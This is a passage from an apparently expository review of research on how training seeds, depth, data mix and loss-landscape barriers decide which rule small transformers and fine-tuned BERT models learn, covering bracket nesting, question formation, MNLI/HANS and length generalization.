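Both rules give the right answers in training, so those answers don't determine which rule a network learns. That depends on which rule the architecture and training method make easier to learn and, when neither is clearly easier, on the seed.

### Which rules the parentheses networks learned

The 270 parentheses networks cover 18 configurations, which combine three depths, three strengths of weight decay and two widths. Each configuration has 15 networks, made by training from five sets of initial weights with three orders of the data each. Li and colleagues looked for groups using t-SNE, which maps networks with similar answers to the OOD strings close together. They found one group that followed a counting rule, one that followed a nesting rule, and a smaller one that classified OOD strings by their first symbol alone. They concluded that rule-following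 is categorical.

A t-SNE map can make groups look more separate than they are, so the accuracies themselves are a useful check:

| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy of exactly 0% | In between | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 75 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 72 | 13 |

The conclusion holds up well for one-layer networks. Most of them accepted every OOD string, and most of the rest were the 18 first-symbol networks, which scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers. Although many rules lie between counting and nesting, these networks mainly learned one of the two simplest rules in that range.

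The deeper networks are harder to classify. The distribution of accuracy over all 270 networks has a peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. But most networks with two or three layers scored in between, and only three rejected every OOD string. About half of all the networks settled below 20% or above 80% before training ended. The others may have learned a partial check for violations, or no simple rule.

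Depth and weight decay strongly affected which rule the networks learned, but width made no significant difference. Two-layer networks learned nesting most reliably. Only about 2% of them scored below 20%, while 20 of the 90 three-layer networks scored below 10%. Weight decay pushed one-layer networks toward counting and two-layer networks toward nesting. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned counting, and all 30 two-layer networks with a weight decay of 0.01 learned nesting.

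Because the map pools all these configurations, its groups partly reflect the settings. Li and colleagues used only depth, width and weight decay to predict which networks would nest. Given a random pair of networks, one that nested and one that did not, the prediction ranked the nesting one higher 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The seed still mattered, since six of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay produced both nesting and non-nesting networks. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, often shifted OOD accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and by more than 90 in the most extreme case. But 15 networks per configuration are too few to show whether any single configuration has separate modes.

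The first-symbol networks show how a heuristic can go unnoticed. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they make up 60% of the networks with those settings. The first symbol is a poor predictor of validity on the training strings, because many invalid strings also begin with an opening parenthesis. These networks still scored at least 99% on in-distribution data, so they must have also been using something else there.

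The simplest explanation is that they require both equal counts and an opening parenthesis at the start. In distribution, every invalid string has unequal counts, so the first-symbol requirement never changes the answer. In the OOD strings, the counts are always equal, so the answer depends only on the first symbol. Most one-layer networks seemed to go through a stage in training when they used the first symbol. Li and colleagues suggest that weight decay then removes this heuristic, because the network can fit the training data without it.

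### Different circuits behind the nesting rule

Networks that learn the nesting rule don't all apply it the same way. Li and colleagues examined where each attention head attends from the end-of-string marker. They classified a head as hierarchical if its attention distinguished violations from other positions in one of two ways on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

A violation-detecting head attends more to violations than to other symbols. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other symbols. In `()))`, the depth goes 1, 0, −1, −2, so the last symbol is a violation and a sign-matching head attends mostly to the third and fourth symbols. In `())(`, the depth ends at zero, so the head attends mostly to the first, second and fourth symbols and gives little attention to the third, which is the one that shows the string is invalid.

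Networks with either type of head usually followed the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks that showed at least one such head when run on in-distribution strings, 96% rejected most of the out-of-distribution strings.

To test whether the heads cause this behavior, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all preceding symbols. OOD accuracy fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help find violations, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads had therefore interfered with the rule that their presence predicted. Altering one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, led to the same conclusion.

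This may be because every OOD string, such as `())(`, ends at depth zero, so a head that keeps to the sign-matching pattern attends away from the evidence that the string is invalid. But a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in distribution switched to favoring violations on the OOD strings.

Weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol heuristic. Li and colleagues suggest they are either side effects of learning to nest or useful parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Making all attention uniform lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so this accuracy reveals little about the heads' role.

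About a third of the two- and three-layer networks that rejected most OOD strings had no hierarchical head on in-distribution strings. The group of nesting networks on the t-SNE map therefore contains networks with helpful heads, networks with harmful ones and networks with neither. These aren't necessarily three separate modes, because the classification applies an 80% cutoff to a continuous score, and a network just below the cutoff could be almost the same as one just above it.

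An earlier result explains how a network can manage without such heads. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied networks that predict the next symbol in strings with several types of bracket, such as `[()]`. To know which closing bracket can come next, a network needs the type of the last bracket still open. Pairs that have already closed are irrelevant. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network can solve the task perfectly for strings of any length only if the contributions of each matched pair cancel out:

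contribution of opening bracket + contribution of its closing bracket = 0.

After the cancellation, only the brackets still open contribute. Many attention patterns allow this, including uniform attention, so a network can handle nesting without any head that visibly follows the string's structure.

In the same study, Wen and colleagues measured how much attention varies with the seed alone. They trained two-layer networks from 40 random initializations and compared their attention patterns on one string. The average squared distance between two networks was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the networks were at least 97% accurate in distribution. When they restricted the first layer to outputting only each bracket's type and depth, the distance fell to 0.24, so most of the variation depended on the first layer being unrestricted.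 These averages show that attention can vary nearly as much as random patterns do while accuracy stays high, but they don't show whether the patterns form clusters.

### Question formation with only the seed changed

Early studies of question formation found that transformers hardly ever learned the hierarchical rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that those studies had stopped training too soon, because out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising long after in-distribution accuracy had leveled off. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers. At intermediate depths, most seeds eventually passed 80% out-of-distribution accuracy, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. Li and colleagues' parentheses networks show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with two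 layers doing better than one or three.

The training objective matters too. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives with five seeds each. With the paper's standard settings, some seeds reached 100% when the network was trained to predict every word of the statement and the question. No seed did under the other objectives, which scored the network only on the question or on part of it.

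Li and colleagues' question-formation networks test the effect of the seed better than their parentheses networks do, because all 79 had six layers and the same settings. All had perfect in-distribution accuracy, and the published detection rates imply that about 53 favored the hierarchical rule on OOD sentences. In 59 networks, Li and colleagues found an early head that attended to the main auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Networks with this head were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule, but disabling it changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point. As with the parentheses networks, the presence of a head can predict which rule a network follows even if the head isn't part of the circuit that carries out the rule.

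The clearest evidence for separate modes comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained models on question formation with 80 seeds per setting and varied the number of layers. With three layers, out-of-distribution accuracy across seeds had a single peak near 70%, and few seeds reached 100%. With six layers, most seeds reached 100%, while a smaller group ended near 0%.

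The three-layer networks cluster around one value, so they do not form a continuum between the two rules. Zhao and colleagues suggest that networks of this size lack the capacity to apply either rule consistently. The networks may all have found much the same partial solution, but similar scores do not establish this, because two networks can each be right on 70% of sentences without being right on the same ones. Comparing their answers sentence by sentence would help settle this.

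Accuracy could exaggerate the split among the six-layer networks because, as with the parentheses, a slight preference for one auxiliary can decide nearly every answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the OOD sentences, which depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct word. The distribution of losses still had more than one peak, and the dip test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak.

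The split in loss is stronger evidence than the accuracies. Loss cannot go below zero, so successful networks will always cluster at that end, but no upper limit forces the failures to cluster too. All 80 networks had the same settings, so the split can only come from the seed. However, loss only measures behavior, and each peak could contain several circuits, as happens among the nesting networks.

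### How the data mix and unstable training affect the split

The training data contains a second task in which the network repeats a statement. These statements can include structures that are absent from the training questions. In a center-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs that do wait, the extra clause comes at the end and each verb stays next to its subject.

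Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed only the copied sentences and trained 50 seeds on each version. Without center-embedded copies, no seed learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copies were center-embedded, most seeds favored the hierarchical rule, but replacing 1% of them with right-branching sentences made that rule noticeably less common. When 99% of the copies were right-branching, the networks consistently followed the linear rule. When all of them were, the networks learned neither rule, and OOD accuracy was about 25%, the level of guessing.

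Zhao and colleagues found that the mix of training data affects how many seeds fall into each of the two groups, but doesn't necessarily eliminate either group. When 10% of the copies were center-embedded, some seeds scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copies were center-embedded, some seeds learned the linear rule.

Many runs in the 2024 study never settled down. Their in-distribution accuracy was steady, but their OOD accuracy swung up and down until the end of training. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

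TV = (1/T) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where T is the number of checkpoints, taken every 2,000 steps. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6, and one that stays at 100% has a total variation of 0.

Every stable run on these mixed datasets ended at 0% or 100% accuracy. A plot of final accuracy against total variation was shaped like a horseshoe, with stable runs at the two ends and unstable ones in the middle. The same shape appeared in a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present tense. Mixed data made unstable runs more common. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracies are "clearly bimodal only when we exclude unstable training runs."

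Excluding those runs could create the two peaks by itself. Suppose each network has an internal bias toward one rule or the other, and all these biases drift by the same small amount during training. The drift will change many answers in an evenly balanced network but hardly any in a strongly biased one. The balanced networks will look unstable for that reason alone, so removing them empties the middle of the distribution even if the biases form a continuum.

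Zhao and colleagues' six-layer result shows two groups even with the unstable runs included. They also trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as the earlier study, which may have given more runs time to settle. An unstable run's final accuracy depends partly on when the researchers stopped training. Comparing the same seeds at several points in training would show whether the runs between the two groups eventually join one of them.

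A middling score can also come from memorization. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the center-embedded copies. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. An OOD accuracy of 60% might therefore come from a network that has memorized some structures, one that was still switching between the rules when training stopped, or one that consistently applies a partial rule, and a histogram of final accuracies can't distinguish these cases.

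When networks have to apply a rule to unfamiliar cases, different seeds can produce either separate groups or a continuous range of results. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports both in two-layer transformers. In a task that involved updating rows of cells, the seeds split into two groups for two of eight patterns, and some networks found a consistent alternative rule. In a second task, which used chains of integer operations, results varied continuously across seeds. The paper suggests that the explicit steps in the second task gave training a more reliable signal.

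### Both rules inside one network

A network whose answers follow one rule may still contain the other. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both rules inside the same question-formation networks by switching off attention heads without changing any weights. After 15,000 of its 300,000 training steps, one network had an OOD accuracy of 30%. Using 100 OOD sentences to decide which of its 48 heads to keep, they found a subset that behaved like the hierarchical rule, with an OOD accuracy of 100%. They then searched for heads that did well on the training data but badly on those OOD sentences, and found a subset that behaved like the linear rule, scoring 100% in distribution and 0% on OOD sentences.

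Both subsets remained detectable for most of training, even as the whole network moved closer to the hierarchical rule. A search over 48 heads might find almost any behavior, so the researchers repeated the searches in networks with random weights, where they failed. The researchers also tried 128 combinations of search settings on networks whose training data included 10,000 examples fitting only the hierarchical rule, and found no linear subset. The linear circuit therefore seems to form only when the training data is compatible with the linear rule.

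The networks may therefore be hybrids, though finding a subset of heads that can carry out a rule does not prove that the whole network uses that rule. If both circuits contribute, accuracy could have two peaks because one circuit nearly always has a clearly stronger effect than the other, even though the strength of the weaker circuit varies continuously from seed to seed. Measuring the two circuits separately in Zhao and colleagues' 80 networks would test this.

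In networks with only one head per layer, the searches on average found neither rule, even though the full networks had an OOD accuracy of about 70%. Ahuja and colleagues could not say what determines which auxiliary these networks produce.

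## Sentence inference with fine-tuned BERT models, and what loss barriers show

Researchers designed the bracket and question datasets to fit two rules, but ordinary text can also fit more than one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give the best-known early example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by continuing its training on a narrower task. They did this 100 times, starting each run from the same pretrained weights and changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

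### One hundred models with nearly the same test score

The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection covering many genres of English. On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of pairs, and all 100 models got 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong.

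McCoy and colleagues then used an out-of-distribution test called HANS, which includes pairs where simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The results for all five constructions that defeat the word-overlap shortcut were:

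| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

McCoy and colleagues reported no test for separate peaks, but their figures rule out a split as clean as the one in the six-layer question-formation networks. If every model had scored either 0% or 66% on the swaps, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of about 30 points. The actual standard deviation was 17, which means that many models must have scored in between. Across the five constructions combined, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 14 for an even spread over that range. The scores are therefore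 somewhat more concentrated around the middle than an even spread, though there could still be a small extra peak at the low end.

McCoy and colleagues proposed the explanation that the loss has many local minima, points where any small change to the weights increases the loss. If many of these are equally easy to reach, small chance differences in training determine which one a model reaches.

### Measuring the barriers

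Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the loss between the same 100 models. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they built a series of intermediate models

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured the loss of each on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five BERT models with the best word-overlap accuracy to the five with the worst. They found large loss barriers between the two groups and much smaller ones within each. Earlier results on image networks had given them reason to expect no barriers, because the BERT models shared all of their pretraining. According to *Model Merging* (2026), Frankle and colleagues found that copies of an image network that share just the early part of training end up in one linearly connected region.

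They used two measures of a barrier. Barrier height compares the loss along the line with a straight-line average of the losses at its ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))].

The convexity gap is the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ)).

Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier height is 0, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.2, because the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between the second and fourth points. The difference matters in practice because moving a short way in from a trained model often lowers the loss.

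In this approach, a basin is a region where the weights of any group of models can be averaged, in any proportions, and the resulting model's loss will exceed the average of their losses, taken in the same proportions, by at most a small tolerance ε. No two models in the basin therefore have a convexity gap larger than ε.

Juneja and colleagues looked for basins by computing the convexity gap for every pair of models and applying spectral clustering. This method treats a small gap as a strong link, maps the models to points so that strongly linked models are close together, and then divides the points into groups. It put 88 models in one cluster and 12 in the other. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on the word-overlap examples, and the smaller one 9.6%. Their averages on ordinary MNLI pairs were 84.4% and 83.9%.

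Juneja and colleagues describe models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and those in the larger one as using heuristics based on syntax. Their main evidence comes from a different part of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The artist slept". Models in the smaller cluster avoided this mistake more often, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that this was because they had not learned to recognize clauses.

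This interpretation is plausible, but the labels are only approximate. Every word of "The artist slept" appears in the premise, so a model that strictly followed the word-overlap rule would get this example wrong too. Juneja and colleagues call the better models "generalizing", but their average of 30.1% is well below chance.

### Two clusters or a gradient

Spectral clustering divides any set of models into as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting two clusters is not in itself evidence for two modes. The table of gaps is stronger evidence, because blocks of connected models appeared when Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by accuracy and colored each pair by its gap.

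Cluster membership explains only about 30% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy, based on the reported averages and spreads. The other 70% is variation within the clusters, mostly the larger one, whose standard deviation was 11 points. The clusters' accuracy ranges probably overlap. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16%, and if accuracies in the larger cluster follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 models should score below that.

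Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that the link between cluster and performance is continuous. Models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one. So a model's distance from the boundary gives information about its behavior beyond its cluster label.

Their best evidence for distinct groups comes from following models during training on another task, deciding whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. As training continued, models in the weaker cluster that were near the boundary drifted toward the other cluster, while models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. If this pattern holds generally, training gradually empties the space between the clusters, as one would expect if the models formed two distinct groups.

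However, the Quora clusters hardly differed in out-of-distribution behavior. On a test with rearranged words, their average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.436 and 0.424. Relative to the spread within each cluster, they differed more clearly on ordinary Quora questions. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be what separates the clusters. The MNLI clusters differed much more in behavior, but the finding that models settle into their clusters does not come from MNLI.

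The clusters also depended on the task and the training method. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 BERT models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a single outlier accounted for all the substantial gaps. On MNLI, training the output layer alone before training the whole network shrank the gaps and removed the strong clustering. This suggests that the random output layer every ordinary run starts with helps cause the split.

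RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had barriers of a similar size but no clear clusters. This suggests that barriers can vary from pair to pair without dividing the models into groups, as would be expected in a continuum. A forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, cites the RoBERTa result as evidence that longer pretraining makes fine-tuned models linearly connected, but that is hard to reconcile with barriers as large as BERT's.

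### From basins to mechanisms

A barrier between two models is a fact about their weights. To connect barriers to mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues defined mechanistic similarity in terms of what a network ignores. Suppose each input has several independent properties, such as the object in a picture and the position of an added box. A network is invariant to a property if changing that property at random leaves its average loss the same:

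L(original data) = average L(data with property i changed at random).

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same properties. The networks in the box experiment described earlier are dissimilar because moving the box at random hurts the performance of only the network that relies on the box.

This definition helps predict how networks will behave when inputs change, but it is coarser than defining a mechanism as an internal computation. Two networks that add perfectly modulo 59 have the same invariances even if one multiplies waves and the other averages points. The definition also does not measure how much a network relies on a feature. A network that relies slightly on the box and one that relies on it heavily both fail the invariance test, so they fall into the same class. Sorting models this way would produce separate kinds even if their reliance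 on the box varied smoothly.

Lubana and colleagues claim that two trained networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons. They write in the abstract that they "demonstrate" this, but in the main text they present it as a conjecture. They show that it holds for a simplified problem with one hidden layer, and support it with experiments on larger image networks. In one experiment, they took networks that relied on the boxes and fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks generally stayed linearly connected to their starting points and kept relying on the boxes. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and their reliance on the boxes changed.

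Even if the conjecture is true, connected networks aren't necessarily similar. Consider a model that predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on data where x₁, x₂ and y are always equal. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input and (0, 1) use only the second, but both fit the data perfectly, as does every point on the line between them. So there is no barrier between two models that rely on different inputs, and the models between them use both inputs in continuously varying proportions. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are an exception, but suggest that such exceptions are mainly theoretical in neural networks.

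Some evidence also comes from inside the BERT models. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst models on the word-overlap examples and fed the output of one model's early layers directly into another model's later layers. Accuracy barely fell for any pair when they switched models early in the network. When they switched after about three-quarters of the layers, accuracy fell substantially if the models came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group.

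The two groups therefore seem to build similar features in their early layers and use them differently near the end. This is better evidence for a difference in mechanism than a loss barrier alone. But Brown and colleagues left out the 80 models with intermediate scores, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the difference is gradual.

### Reordered neurons and curved paths

A straight-line barrier can appear between two networks that do exactly the same thing, as with the two versions of the |x| network described earlier. With only two neurons, the loss also rises along every curved path between them, so they look like isolated solutions. The spare third neuron opens a curved path but doesn't lower the straight-line barrier. To remove that barrier, we have to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. So whether two solutions appear isolated depends on the network's width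 and the order of its neurons, even when their mechanism is the same.

Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, tested how much of the barrier between real networks comes from the order of their neurons. They were following up a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that any two solutions found by ordinary training have no significant barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. In each layer, they paired the neurons of two networks to maximise the total similarity of their activity.

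In wide, fully connected image networks, the barrier disappeared after this alignment. In narrow ones, some of it remained, though Benzing and colleagues point out that a better reordering might exist, since nobody can try them all. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, usually kept a noticeable barrier even when they were wide, and it grew when the learning rate was high. Benzing and colleagues conclude that training with high learning rates finds different solutions. That inference is reasonable, but a barrier that remains after one method of alignment doesn't show how the solutions differ.

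Differences in neuron order probably don't explain why the BERT models form separate clusters. Juneja and colleagues applied an alignment method by Ainsworth and colleagues, which, according to *BUMP* (2026), can reduce the barrier between some networks to zero. For neurons within the attention heads, the method found no better order than the existing one. This makes sense because all the BERT models started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons already corresponded.

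Curved paths are a more serious problem for the idea of isolated minima. Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between a model from one BERT group and a model from the other along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The two kinds of model therefore belong to a connected set of solutions with low ordinary loss. But the loss on the word-overlap examples peaked partway along the path, so the models there are worse at word overlap than those at either end, rather than a blend of the two.

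This counts against the explanation of McCoy and colleagues, at least if by local minima they mean separate valleys. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) says that later experiments overturned the older belief that minima are isolated. Lubana and colleagues cite a general theorem about such paths, but it is less relevant to BERT. According to one online commenter who checked the proof, the theorem needs a layer with two hidden neurons per training example. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so that layer would need about 786,000 hidden neurons, while each MLP layer in BERT has 3,072.

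*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that curvature keeps models from moving along the low-loss paths between them. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move off the path. Noise in training tends to push weights toward places where many nearby settings also have a low loss, so a stretch of path with high curvature can act as a barrier even if the loss along it is flat. In image networks, these barriers lasted until later in training than ordinary loss barriers did. Curvature barriers would explain how the BERT models could settle into two clusters without being surrounded by high loss.

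The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* separately objects that one basin may contain more than one algorithm. Its example is a network learning modular addition, which at first answers almost entirely from memorized examples while the circuit for the general algorithm is already forming. The loss mainly reflects the memorization, so a plot of it would show little sign of the general algorithm. One reply points out that under a stricter definition, where points share a basin only if they share an algorithm, the network passes through many basins during training.

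The example is a good reason not to assume that all 88 models in the larger BERT cluster work the same way. Some could be hybrids, like the question-formation networks that contained circuits for both rules. But the example is about networks partway through training, so it doesn't show that finished models on opposite sides of a barrier share a mechanism.

### Larger transformers

Transformers have many symmetries besides reordering their neurons. For example, an attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O. For any invertible matrix M, replacing V with VM and O with M⁻¹O leaves the product VO unchanged. M can vary continuously, so infinitely many pairs of V and O give the same head. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to handle several of these symmetries by learning an alignment between models instead of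 calculating it from their weights.

Li and Shen (2026) extended this approach to much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They used gradient descent to adjust the symmetries of both models and minimize the loss on the line between them. For a pair of one-billion-parameter Pythia language models, the barrier was 4.60 with no alignment and 4.75 after a standard method that made the weights as similar as possible. Learned alignment reduced it to 0.23. For a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, the barrier fell from 8.10 to 1.53.

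A large barrier between two separately pretrained transformers is therefore poor evidence that they use different mechanisms. In the billion-parameter Pythia pair, about 95% of the barrier came from how the weights were represented, which a simpler alignment method would not have revealed at all.

The remaining barrier is harder to interpret because it isn't purely an effect of the seed. The two Pythia models also differed in their training data, since one used a version with duplicates removed. The barrier also looks larger when measured by the convexity gap, as Juneja and colleagues did. The loss fell just inside each end of the line before rising in the middle, and the reported values imply a convexity gap of at least 0.53, more than twice the barrier height. The merged models had also lost abilities. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 83.9% for an original model to 64.4%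 for a merged one, so a low barrier on one kind of text doesn't mean that the models in between work as well as those at the ends.

Li and Shen did not study models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, where these symmetries should matter less. Applying learned alignment to the two BERT clusters would directly test whether the barrier between them reflects a difference in mechanism.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

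Few studies of larger models have used close to 100 fine-tuning runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and uses three seeds itself. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on a range of standard language tasks. On a task that asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, the scores had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Scores on ordinary tests can vary with the seed much more than they did on MNLI, but three or five runs are too few to show whether the scores cluster around a few values.

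McCoy and colleagues started every model from the same pretrained weights, and guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the models vary even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested a version of this idea with 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models learned from statements about the distances and angles between 5,175 cities, without seeing the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate a new kind of angle from four cities, which were either all in the Americas or all outside them. In the out-of-distribution test, each set of four included cities from both regions.

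The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned some of the pretrained models many times. The pretraining seed explained 90% of the variance in one set of runs and 74% in another. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone was enough to produce a good model. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the others, a seed's original score barely predicted the scores of the new combinations.

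Yang and Park sorted the 278 models into four tiers, using their own cutoffs. There were 216 models at or below 20.5%, 47 between there and 30%, 12 between 30% and 40%, and 3 at 40% or above. The counts fall with each tier and show no sign of a second peak among the successful models, although tiers this wide could hide one. This looks more like a single group with a long upper tail than two modes.

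Yang and Park also traced the difference to the models' internal representations. They trained two poor models to match a good model's activity in the fifth of their six layers, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The poor models' accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left them near 7%. When they repeated the first procedure with 274 different models as the one to copy, the recipient's accuracy varied by degree. It had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the copied model generalized when fine-tuning could change that model's representation only slowly.

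Part of this carries over to real language models. Pythia comes in ten versions that differ only in their pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned each version on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. When the questions were about people the models had never seen such a question about, accuracy across seeds ranged from 21% to 32% with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% with 410 million. Copying a late layer from a strong seed raised the weakest of the smaller models from 22% to 40%, while copying an early layer helped no more than restraining the model's own representation.

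## Length generalization and multiple-choice answering: success or failure by seed

The six-layer question-formation networks that split into two groups come from a broader study of why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Zhao and colleagues also trained many seeds on arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks and looked at the distribution of scores at each model size. Many of these populations split into one group that succeeds and one that fails. Unlike a question-formation network that scores 0%, which is following the linear rule, a network that fails at these tasks may not be following any alternative rule.

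### Adding and counting beyond the training length

Two of the tasks test length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in the training data. In the counting task, a transformer receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Zhao and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, the network writes the answer starting with the ones digit, and every digit has a marker showing which digits line up. Training problems had up to 35 digits and test problems had 40. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

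Zhao and colleagues varied network size by adding either layers or attention heads per layer, and trained 250 seeds of each size on counting and 200 on addition. Every seed of the smallest addition networks failed at 40 digits, so the scores had a single peak near zero. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, a second peak appeared at high accuracy, without the first peak drifting upward or slowly splitting in two beforehand.

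To measure how abruptly the distribution changed, they compared each size with the largest one using the Wasserstein distance. For two populations of n networks, this means sorting the scores in each, pairing them in order, and calculating

W₂ = √[(1/n) · Σ (x_i − y_i)²],

where x_i and y_i are the i-th lowest scores. Suppose that all the largest networks score 100%, while at some smaller size a share p score 100% and the rest score 0%. The distance between the two populations is then √(1 − p). In the addition task, the distance fell sharply at the size where the second peak appeared, so a substantial share of seeds must have begun to succeed at once. From there on, the share of successful seeds rose gradually with size, as did their average score.

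Zhao and colleagues interpret the sharp fall as the point where a network is just large enough to learn the task. The counting results fit this interpretation, because every one-layer network was almost perfect at length 30 and every one failed at length 60.

When scores across seeds form two peaks, a small change in the share of seeds that succeed can look like a breakthrough. If 45% of seeds succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the average score rises by about ten points, but the most common outcome switches from failure to success. Someone who trains a single network at each size could see a steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve among the seeds in their counting experiments. Sharing a seed number doesn't make networks of different sizes comparable, because the same seed gives them unrelated initial weights.

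As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, the share of successful seeds fell before rising again. The average score of the successful networks improved throughout, so an average over all seeds would have given the false impression that wider networks had become worse at generalizing.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes tiny arithmetic networks in which changing the order of numerical operations, or the device that ran them, flipped individual seeds between success and failure without detectably changing the average success rate. This is a good reason to study the distribution of outcomes across seeds rather than try to explain why one seed succeeded.

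### Answering multiple-choice questions

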